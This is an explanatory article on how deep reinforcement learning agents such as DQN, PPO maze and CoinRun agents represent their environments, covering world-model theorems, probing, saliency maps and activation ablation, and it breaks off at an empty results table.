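# How deep reinforcement learning agents represent their environments, and how those representations change during training

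## What an agent's representation is, and why training keeps changing it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward, without being shown the correct action. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to turn what the agent observes into a choice of action. The network starts with random weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them so that the agent collects more reward. Training doesn't explicitly require the network to represent its surroundings, but researchers who look inside trained networks often find numbers that track things in the game, such as the position of an obstacle or a goal. It is still an open question how much of the environment such a network represents, how training produces that representation, and how far it helps researchers predict what the agent will do. Most of the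 work on these questions concerns fairly small convolutional networks that play video games or solve mazes.

### Observation, action, reward

At each step, an agent gets an observation from its environment, usually an image, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward along with the next observation. For example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a maze task adapted from Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and gets a reward of 10 when it reaches a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. Every other step gives no reward.

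The state is everything that determines what can happen next, while the observation is only what the agent receives. In the maze the two are nearly the same, because the image shows all the walls, the mouse and the cheese. A single frame of Pong, however, leaves out part of the state, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. Training tries to find a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

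$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Langosco and colleagues set it to 0.999, so cheese 100 steps away still counts for $10 \times 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.05. With a discount of 0.9 it would count for less than 0.0003, and the agent would have almost no reason to set off. (Their training code also rescales rewards, which changes the units but not the comparison.)

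The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. The superscript shows that the value depends on the policy. In the maze, a square's value depends on the walls, the cheese, and how well the mouse acts from that square onward.

### Two ways to update the network

The deep Q-network (DQN) learns values and uses them to choose actions. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a convolutional network to estimate future reward from raw pixels, with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the method computes a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value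 of the best next action. It then changes the weights a little to reduce the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and that target. Much of the target is itself a network's estimate, and no human supplies it. The 2015 version computes targets with a frozen older copy of the network and draws its training steps at random from a store of past experience, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. That version exceeded human-level scores on 29 of 49 Atari games.

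Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Its network has an actor, which outputs action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates the value of the current state. After a stretch of play, PPO compares how each action turned out with the critic's estimate, and the difference is the advantage $A$. The basic update moves the weights along $A \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which makes actions that went better than expected more likely and the others less likely. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) uses a corrected form of the same update. Because PPO trains on the same batch several times, it also limits how much it changes the policy. Once an action's probability has moved more than 20% from what it was when the agent collected the batch, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction. In the maze runs, a batch held 256 steps from each of many parallel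 copies of the game. PPO made three passes over it, each in eight minibatches of 2,048 steps, then discarded it and collected a new one with the changed policy. The full run lasted 200 million steps, or thousands of these rounds.

Both methods are model-free: neither trains a separate component to predict what the environment will do next.

### From pixels to an action

The maze network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its design comes from the larger network in Espeholt and colleagues' paper, without the recurrent part that gave the original a memory. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) describe the convolutional part layer by layer in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* and say it is still the standard image encoder for this kind of work.

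The input is a 64 by 64 image with three colour values per pixel. A filter in the first layer is a block of 27 weights, covering three by three pixels in three colours. The network multiplies each weight by the matching value in a patch of the image, then adds up the products and a constant to get one activation. Repeating this with the same weights at every position produces a grid of activations called a channel. If the filter responds to yellow, its channel has high values wherever there is yellow, so a channel works as a map of one feature. Filters in later layers take small patches of all the channels in the previous layer as input and can respond to combinations of features.

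The layers come in three sequences, each made up of a convolution, a pooling step and two residual blocks, in that order. The pooling step halves the width and height of the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small window. A residual block passes its input through two convolutions and adds the result back to the input, so it can leave a channel nearly unchanged or add something new to it.

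Pooling shrinks the grids from 64 by 64 to 32 by 32, then 16 by 16, then 8 by 8. After the first residual block of the second sequence, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) focused on this layer in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* and found channels in it that track the cheese's position.

There is a hard limit on what one of those activations can depend on. Each convolution widens the window of the original image that can affect an activation, and Trumpp and colleagues compute its size with a simple recursion:

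$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}$$

Here $r_l$ is the width of the window at layer $l$, $k_l$ is the width of the filter, and $j_{l-1}$ is the number of image pixels between neighbouring positions in the grid below. The window is 3 pixels wide after the first layer, 21 at the end of the first sequence, and 45 at the layer with 32,768 activations. The mazes fill a 25 by 25 grid of squares, so 45 pixels is about 17 squares. At that layer, the network can't have finished computing anything that depends on a whole large maze, such as the length of a winding route from corner to corner, so later layers have to combine information from different parts of the maze. By the last convolution, the window is 141 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image.

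The flattening step then unrolls the final 128 channels, each an 8 by 8 grid, into one list of 8,192 numbers. A dense layer takes this list as input and has a separate weight for each pair of input and output. With the usual 256 outputs, that makes about 2.1 million weights, more than half of the whole network. Because the dense layer has separate weights for each position, while the convolutions apply the same filters everywhere, it is the easiest place for the network to treat the top-right corner differently from the bottom-left.

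Two small output layers take the 256 numbers as input. The value head produces a single estimate of $V$. The policy head produces 15 scores, one for each action, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. All Procgen games share the same 15 actions, but 11 of them do nothing in Maze, as *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes.

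The maze network has no memory and receives one frame at a time, so it computes every activation from the current image alone. Its representation of the cheese, if it has one, is the way those activations change when the cheese moves.

### What "the network represents the cheese" could mean

The claim that this network represents the position of the cheese means, at its weakest, that an observer can decode the position from the network's activations. To show this, a researcher records activations on a few thousand mazes, trains a linear probe to predict the cheese's position on most of them, and tests the probe on the rest.

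A high score on that test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cheese is visible in the image and a flexible enough classifier could find it in the raw pixels without using the agent's network. The score should be compared with the same probe's scores on the pixels and on an untrained network with random weights. The probe also has to stay simple, or it may find the cheese itself. The network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained on mazes where the cheese always lay in the top-right five by five squares. On mazes like those, a probe could score fairly well by locating the corner, so the cheese's position in the test mazes has to vary independently of everything else.

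An agent may not use a quantity that can be decoded from its network, so testing whether it does requires a causal intervention. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in certain channels with activations from a different maze and let the rest of the network run as usual. If those channels affect behaviour only through information about the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change almost nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should shift the mouse's choices towards that location. Both comparisons are needed, because the first detects channels that also carry information about the walls.

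Interventions can also mislead. A large edit can produce activations that never occurred in training, and the mouse may then change course only because the edit broke the network. An edit that doesn't change the mouse's behavior doesn't prove that the information is unused, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

The most ambitious reading is that the network contains a model of how the world changes. Such a model represents what actions do, for example that a step left from one square leads to another, or that a step up runs into a wall. People also use "world model" for a representation of the present state, such as the position of the cheese and the layout of the walls, but evidence for that is often no evidence that the network models the effects of actions. A network could encode the whole maze perfectly and select actions through learned associations, without computing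 the result of any move.

A critic's value estimates can reflect how movement works without containing the rules of movement themselves. For a mouse that takes the shortest route, a square $d$ steps from the cheese is worth roughly $10 \times 0.999^{d}$. A critic that gets this right carries information about route lengths, which depend on the rules of movement. If a new rule let the mouse jump two squares at a time, the old values would be wrong, and they wouldn't be enough to work out the new ones. An agent that represented the rules separately could change one rule and calculate new values.

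A good value estimate is therefore not enough to show that an agent represents its environment's dynamics. A researcher would want to decode the state that would follow each possible action, including actions the agent does not take, more accurately than a probe that reads only the present state. The researcher would then need to edit that predicted outcome and see the agent's choice of action change to match. Accurate behaviour in familiar mazes is not sufficient evidence, because learned associations can also produce it.

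### Why the learning problem moves

An ordinary image classifier learns from a fixed set of labeled images. In reinforcement learning, both the inputs and the training targets change as the network trains, even if the environment stays the same.

The pictures change because the policy determines which ones the agent sees. Early in training the mouse moves more or less at random, so in a large maze it spends most of its time near the start. As it improves, it reaches the far side more often, and images with the mouse close to the cheese become common. Filters that tell apart the first few corridors may become less useful, and filters that separate two squares beside the cheese may become more useful. Consecutive frames also look nearly alike, so the data arrive in long correlated runs. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by sampling at random from stored experience, which spreads the training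 data over many past versions of the policy. PPO keeps no such store, so its training data change with the policy from one round to the next.

The labels, or targets, change because they are computed partly from the network's own estimates. Suppose an environment has two states. State A always leads to state B with no reward, B always ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.9. The true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B, but both estimates start at 0. The target for A is its reward of 0 plus 0.9 times the estimate for B, which is also 0, so the estimate for A matches its target. When the estimate for B rises to 1, the target for A rises to 0.9. The estimate for A is now 0.9 too low, even though the states and rewards haven't changed.

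In practice the estimates move in small steps. If each update closes half the gap between an estimate and its target, and both states update at the same time, the first four updates go like this:

| Update | Target for A | Estimate for A afterwards | Estimate for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.619 | 0.938 |

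Training moves the estimate for A toward a target that keeps moving away from it. In a corridor of 50 states, with targets that use one step of lookahead, it takes at least 50 updates for the cheese to affect the estimate at the far end.

Methods like PPO shorten the delay by including several steps of real reward before they use an estimate. Espeholt and colleagues write the target for a stretch of $n$ steps as the discounted rewards along the way plus $\gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$. The last term is still the network's own estimate. In the maze runs, a setting of 0.95 blends short and long stretches, with an average look-ahead of about 20 steps if the episode lasts long enough. When the cheese is much further away than that, most of the target comes from the critic, and real reward constrains the target only when the agent is near the cheese.

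Even a perfect critic would have to keep learning, because the value function depends on the policy. Suppose B offered two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the agent picked between them at random. The true value of B would be 0.5. Once the agent learned to pick the better action, the true value of B would rise to 1, and the true value of A would also double.

A network processes every image with the same filters, so a change that improves the estimate for one state also alters the activations for all the others. In a table of values, an update to B would leave the entry for A unchanged. In the maze network, the actor and the critic also share the convolutional layers, so an error in the value estimates can change the input to the policy.

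The standard methods slow this movement down without stopping it. DQN's frozen copy would hold the target for A at 0 until its next refresh, and then the target would jump. PPO's 20% limit applies within one batch, and the next batch starts from the updated policy. Repeatedly fitting moving targets can also make the network worse at fitting new ones, which Trumpp and colleagues list among the known problems of scaling these agents up.

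Some of the resulting change has no effect on behaviour. Each of the 256 units in the dense layer outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. If training doubled a unit's incoming weights and its constant, and halved its outgoing weights, the unit's activation would double, but the action probabilities and value estimate would stay the same for every image. This is purely representation drift, and a linear probe fitted to the earlier checkpoint would give wrong results even though the unit's effect on the network's outputs is unchanged.

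## What theory says a capable agent must represent

A critic can estimate values well without containing the rules of movement, but only because its agent has a single goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can use its choices alone to estimate the probability that any action leads from any state to any other. "World model" in this theorem means a set of such estimates with a limited error, so it covers the effects of actions as well as the present state. Older work on simplifying decision problems, however, shows that an agent with only one reward, like most of the game-playing agents researchers have examined, can ignore any difference between states that never affects that reward.

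### The world-model theorem

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, where $s'$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that every state can be reached from every other. The last condition excludes environments with irreversible mistakes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there, so the theorem doesn't cover Sokoban agents.

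The agent in this setting gets a goal as an extra input and receives no reward. The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals put these in a fixed sequence, and a goal can also consist of alternatives joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For a cleaning robot, "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has depth 2.

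The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to some depth $n$, its chance of success must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem places no condition on the agent's architecture or training, though it does assume that the agent never randomizes its actions. If $p$ is the true probability of a transition, the observer can then find an estimate $\hat p$ with

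$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error bound shrinks as the goals get deeper or the agent gets better. It is zero for transitions that always or never happen, which would include moves between the squares of an ordinary maze. But for a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.03 at depth 21, even with a perfect agent. That is three times the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable in this sense and still know almost nothing about some unlikely events.

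### Recovering a probability from bets

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. The agent can start with action $a$ and then land in $s'$ at most $k$ times in 10 tries of the transition, or it can start with some other action $b$ and then land in $s'$ more than $k$ times in 10 tries. It returns to $s$ between tries. The agent's first action commits it to one of the bets, so the observer can stop watching before the tries begin.

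If the true probability is 0.7, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, and the two bets have these chances of success:

| $k$ | At most $k$ hits in 10 | More than $k$ hits in 10 | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

The observer raises $k$ one step at a time and notes when the agent first takes the "at most" bet. A perfect agent switches at $k = 7$, and dividing by the 10 tries gives an estimate of 0.7. Richens and colleagues' pseudocode subtracts half a try before dividing and returns 0.65, but their general error bound applies to the ratio without that subtraction. Ten tries give only a coarse estimate, since a perfect agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741.

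Each try adds two sub-goals and the opening action adds one, so these bets have depth 21. The theorem then guarantees an error of at most 0.145 for a perfect agent. Even a fairly inaccurate agent would give the same answer here. Betting on "more than 7" would win 38% of the time, while the better bet would win 62%. This is a relative shortfall of 38%, so any agent with $\delta$ below 0.38 still has to switch at 7. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, a perfect agent would have to handle bets over 2,100 tries, which have depth 4,201.

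Written out in full, the two bets on 10 tries also require a list of all 1,024 possible sequences of hits and misses. For their experiments, Richens and colleagues used simpler bets, on one run of hits against one run of misses. With a probability of 0.7, three hits in a row (0.343) are likelier than a single miss (0.3), but four hits in a row (0.240) are not. If an agent bets on three hits over one miss, but on one miss over four hits, its choices show that the probability lies between about 0.682 and 0.724. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that bets of this kind are enough to estimate the probability, and that the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem. But long runs almost never happen. With a probability of 0.7, the chance of 100 hits in a row is about 3 in 10 quadrillion,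 so no agent could learn to rank such bets from its own successes, and it would have to generalize from something else.

Richens and colleagues ran experiments in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They built agents from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then recovered transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 200, the average error fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least experience to 0.031 for those with the most. Deeper goals hardly reduced the error further, presumably because the rest came from the agent's own errors about the environment. The recovered model was fairly accurate on average even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each learned explicit transition probabilities and planned with them. The experiments therefore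 show that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but not that model-free training produces one.

The procedure recovers nothing from an agent that only looks one step ahead. At depth 1 the bound has a zero in the denominator, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure would work if every goal concerns only the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to hit the target, but not how likely. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions available in a state have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the shared probability is, so the agent's choices don't constrain that probability. An observer learns that the chosen action is at least as likely to work as the others, but each individual probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

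### Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge

A year earlier, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a related theorem about agents that keep working when someone changes the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the theorem shows that an agent with low regret across a family of such interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Intuitively, according to *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an agent that keeps its payoff high despite disturbances must know how some variables directly affect the payoff, what affects those variables, and so on for everything upstream.

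Richens and colleagues point out that this demands strictly more than success at new goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on in the same step. The transition probabilities show that the two go together, but not which one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal without knowing this, unless it has to cope with cut wires. The maze agent's training left a similar ambiguity, because heading for the top-right corner and heading for the cheese both earned the reward. Neither theorem implies that such an agent must tell them apart, because its training never required it to succeed with the cheese elsewhere.

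### What an agent with one reward can ignore

Bisimulation gives an exact rule for which states an agent can safely treat as one. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, define it through groups of states. Two states $s$ and $t$ can belong to the same group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$R(s,a) = R(t,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid t,a)$$

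where $R$ is the expected reward. In other words, both states pay the same for each action and lead to each group with the same probability.

A corridor of ten squares has cheese at one end and a lamp that is randomly on 30% of the time. Each square can occur with the lamp on or off, so there are 20 states. The lamp affects neither movement nor reward, so bisimulation merges the two states for each square, leaving ten. An agent rewarded only for reaching the cheese can act optimally and predict its return perfectly without representing the lamp. An agent that met the conditions of the world-model theorem would also have to handle bets about the lamp, and one could infer the 30% probability from its choices.

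An actor can discard even more information than this. In the corridor, the right move is the same from every square, so the actor doesn't have to represent position. The critic still has to distinguish near squares from far ones to estimate their values correctly. When the two share layers, as in the maze network, those layers may contain information that only the critic uses.

Value equivalence applies the same idea to models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the one-step update that a model gives for a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state:

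$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big]$$

Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if they give the same result for every combination of policy and function. Suppose a step leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 or a state worth 6. A model in which the step always leads to a third state worth 5 predicts the wrong next state every time but gives the same average value. If a new goal makes the state worth 6 worthless, the true average drops to 2, while the wrong model still gives 5, provided the third state keeps its value. Adding policies and functions to the sets rules out more wrong models, and when the sets include all of them, only the true model remains. This is consistent with the world-model theorem, in which the variety of goals also determines the environment.

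*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much information an optimal policy for one goal gives about the environment, for deterministic agents without memory. If an observer starts by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, learning the optimal policy for any non-constant reward provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, the same number needed to write the policy down. Specifying the transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits because they are real numbers, so the policy contains only a small part of the information about them.

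The figure holds because, in an environment with randomly drawn probabilities, there is almost always exactly one best action in every state. Designed environments have many ties. A maze with two equally short routes around a block has more than one optimal policy, and the lamp in the corridor creates pairs of states that a random draw would almost never produce. The exact count doesn't apply in such cases. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent.

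### How the answer depends on the definition

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses "world model" both for systems that predict future observations and for systems that predict in a compressed internal space. It also discusses language models as implicit world models. The same agent can therefore count as having a world model under one definition but not under another.

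Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, deliberately leave out the effects of actions. Their definition looks for a representation of the present state inside the network. Let $\alpha$ turn the state of the world into the network's input, and let $f_1$ turn that input into the activations at some layer. The layer contains a world model if there are two simple functions, $\varphi$ from the world to a simplified description of it and $g$ from the activations to the same description, such that

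$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In the maze, $\varphi$ could map the whole scene to the cheese's coordinates, and $g$ could be a linear probe. The equation then holds when the probe's output matches the true coordinates. Real networks satisfy it only approximately, which Li and colleagues allow for. The function $g$ has to stay simple for the same reason any probe does.

The definition also requires a comparison with the raw pixels. A model counts as "learned" only if no function as simple as $g$ can produce the same description directly from the input. If every kind of object in the maze had one flat colour, a weighted sum of pixel values could give the cheese's coordinates, so a linear probe that recovered them from the network would not show that it had learned a model. The length of the route from mouse to cheese depends on how the walls fit together, and no weighted sum of pixels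 gives that in general. A linear probe that recovered it would be much better evidence that the network had computed something.

Good behaviour is irrelevant under this definition. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they see little point in saying that it has a model of the game. Under the world-model theorem, however, an enormous table with a good action for every goal and history would count as having a world model, because an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its entries. Conversely, a network could encode the whole maze in a form that a linear probe can read and still plan so badly that its choices reveal little about the maze. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what such an agent knows, and that probing may succeed in such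 cases.

Both groups reject an older argument based on the "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimizes the disorder of its environment must have a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic, but it does not seem to be a model of anything.

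### How far the theorem reaches

The original theorem doesn't cover agents that randomize, such as PPO agents, which sample their actions from a probability distribution. Cifuentes extended the proof to cover them when $\delta$ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extended guarantee is also weaker. With 10 tries, a probability of 0.7 and $\delta = 0.2$, the maximum error rises from about 0.16 to 0.37.

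Cifuentes extended the result to agents that see only part of the state. The extension showed that an agent needs skill only for its first action, which chooses the better bet. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action, and the result of each try depends only on the transition probability. This works because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false, and game-playing agents usually face such a penalty because they discount later rewards. The extension also states its goals in terms of true states, which the agent may be unable to see. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would not need to know the transition probabilities.

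Harwood and colleagues call the theorem's goals unnatural because they in effect directly test individual transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues had already noted that the proof needs only a small subset of the goals, and they think other kinds of task would probably also suffice. Nobody has yet shown that the tasks people actually train agents on would suffice.

Another objection is that the agent may be less competent than the observer assumes. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent does badly in the real environment, there can be a different environment in which the same policy would do well. The recovery procedure may then return a model that fits the agent's behaviour but is wrong about the world. Suppose an agent learned that a door opens 7 times in 10, but the lock has since worn and the door now opens only 3 times in 10. The procedure would still recover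 0.7 from the agent's bets. Richens and colleagues partially answer this objection by showing that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Checking its accuracy takes outside evidence of how well the agent does compared with the best possible policy, and finding that policy normally requires already knowing the environment. *World Models in Pieces* suggests certifying only those transitions, such as bottlenecks, where general agents tend to be close to optimal.

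Even when an observer can fully recover a world model from an agent's behavior, the recovery gives little indication of where in the network to look for it. Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is computed from them. But the observer infers a probability such as 0.7 by comparing the agent's answers across a series of goals, and each answer only shows which of two bets is better. The network therefore never needs to represent 0.7 in its activations at any one moment. The information could be spread across the weights in a form that no linear probe can read.

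Researchers usually respond to this problem by intervening on the network's activations. Richens and colleagues think this risks circular reasoning when the aim is to prove that the agent has a world model. An agent that responds sensibly to such interventions copes with changes to its environment, which already requires a causal model according to the 2024 theorem. The worry applies less to narrower claims, such as the claim that one channel steers the mouse towards the cheese, because an experimenter can test them without assuming that the agent is generally competent.

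The biggest gap between these theorems and the agents that researchers have studied most is that those agents have only one goal. In all of these theorems, as *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* notes, the agent is a mapping from a known task or environment to a policy, and the observer infers the agent's model by varying the task. The maze network has no input for a task. The closest an experimenter can come to giving it a new one is to move the cheese, but an agent trained with the cheese in the corner often goes to the corner anyway, so it isn't competent at the new goals. The theorems don't imply that such a network lacks a model of its environment, and bisimulation only identifies what the network could leave out without losing reward. Gradient descent may keep information that the reward never required, and only measurements on the network itself can show whether it did.

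## What can be read from the activations of trained networks

Soon after the first DQN agents appeared, researchers began recording the activations of trained agents and comparing them with what was happening in the game. They have mostly looked for representations of the present state, such as where the ball or the enemy is. There is much less evidence about how networks represent the effects of actions.

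### Maps and heatmaps of Atari agents

Early studies used t-SNE to visualize the activations in the last hidden layer of a DQN. The algorithm represents each frame of play as a dot on a plane and places frames with similar activations close together. *Graying the black box* (2016) applied this method to agents playing Atari games. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) then grouped the dots into clusters and treated the clusters as the states of a simplified decision process, though it described itself as work in progress and lacked numerical scores for its candidate models. Such plots were common in research papers by the time of *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018). However, each plot shows the activations of a single network, so it is unclear how to use one to compare two agents.

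A map of this kind shows which frames produce similar activations in the network, and the researcher has to guess why. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, frames with few bricks left also have high scores. A cluster of such frames could reflect the bricks, the score or something else that changes along with them.

Saliency maps are heatmaps that mark the parts of a single frame that most affect the network's output. One way to make them is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the action scores change, and repeat this across the whole frame. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers for how they used these heatmaps and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further evidence.

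Atrey and colleagues also tested the well-known claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. Agents that play well often open a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall, and saliency maps can highlight that tunnel. If the claim is right, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. The highlight did not follow it when they mirrored the bricks, or when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. This counts against the general claim that such agents recognize tunnels as tunnels. It doesn't prove that the agent ignored the original tunnel, because a network with a dense layer can learn to use a gap on one side of the screen and not on the other. The agent was also one they had trained themselves, with a different algorithm from DQN. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then changing the state of the game to test them.

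### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers studying an agent that played CoinRun went further by editing the network's weights to test their interpretation of it. CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The researchers trained a convolutional network with PPO for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as in the maze run. The network had no memory, so the game drew the player's velocity as two grey squares in the top-left corner of each frame. The coin was the only reward, so the critic's estimate was roughly the discounted probability of finishing the level. The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200.

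The researchers designed the network to be easier to read. They gave it five convolutional layers instead of the twelve in a more standard design. They also left out residual connections, so all information had to pass through every layer. These choices concentrated the features that detected objects in the third convolutional layer, which had 32 channels.

To find these features, the researchers first calculated how much each activation in that layer contributed to the value estimate, which is called attribution. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for frame $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. Their method, integrated gradients, assigns the activations the contributions

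$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In other words, it scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values and averages how sensitive the output is to each one along the way. The contributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$. Suppose the output were simply the product of two activations, both equal to 1. Multiplying each activation by the sensitivity at the end point would credit each with 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1. Integrated gradients credits each with one half.

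The researchers then looked for patterns in the contributions across a few thousand frames. They made a table with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each of the 32 channels, and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table as a sum of a few patterns. The method can't handle negative numbers, so they put the positive and negative contributions in separate rows. Each pattern was a weighted combination of channels, and most were close to a single channel. To see what a pattern responded to, they found the patches of real frames that activated it most.

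Of the four patterns, one corresponded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to either the player or an enemy moving right. Factorizing the activations themselves into 16 patterns also revealed the ends of platforms, the edges of boxes, and walls. Some patterns were mixed, so the same pattern could mean unrelated things in different parts of the image. The coin pattern, for example, also responded to a white velocity square in the top-left corner, which meant that the player was running right at full speed.

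These patterns helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Another time it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw. In one failed level, an enemy passed in front of a real buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory of the buzzsaw, jumped too far and hit it. The researchers hand-picked the failures they analysed, so these cases don't show how often such an analysis would succeed.

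Contributions sometimes had the wrong sign, with a buzzsaw raising the value estimate at one position and lowering it at the next. The researchers suspect that correlated objects cause this. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so if seeing the end of the level should add 2% to the estimate, the network could add 1% for each of them, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same total, but the second gives the wall a negative contribution even though it marks the end of the level.

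One way to study a unit is to start from random noise and adjust the image until it strongly activates that unit. This works well on image classifiers, but beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network it produced only clouds of colour. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) found that typical versions of the method also failed on Atari agents, producing images very different from anything in the game. The CoinRun researchers think the method failed on their network because the game demands little visual skill, so the network can get by with small arrangements of pixels that identify objects in real frames but respond unpredictably to other images.

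### Making the agent blind to a hazard

If the buzzsaw pattern really is how the network detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them and leave its other skills intact. Let $v$ be the pattern, written as a list of 32 channel weights. The researchers multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ before the next layer can use it. Because $v$ was nearly a single channel, this was almost the same as disconnecting that channel. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

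| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
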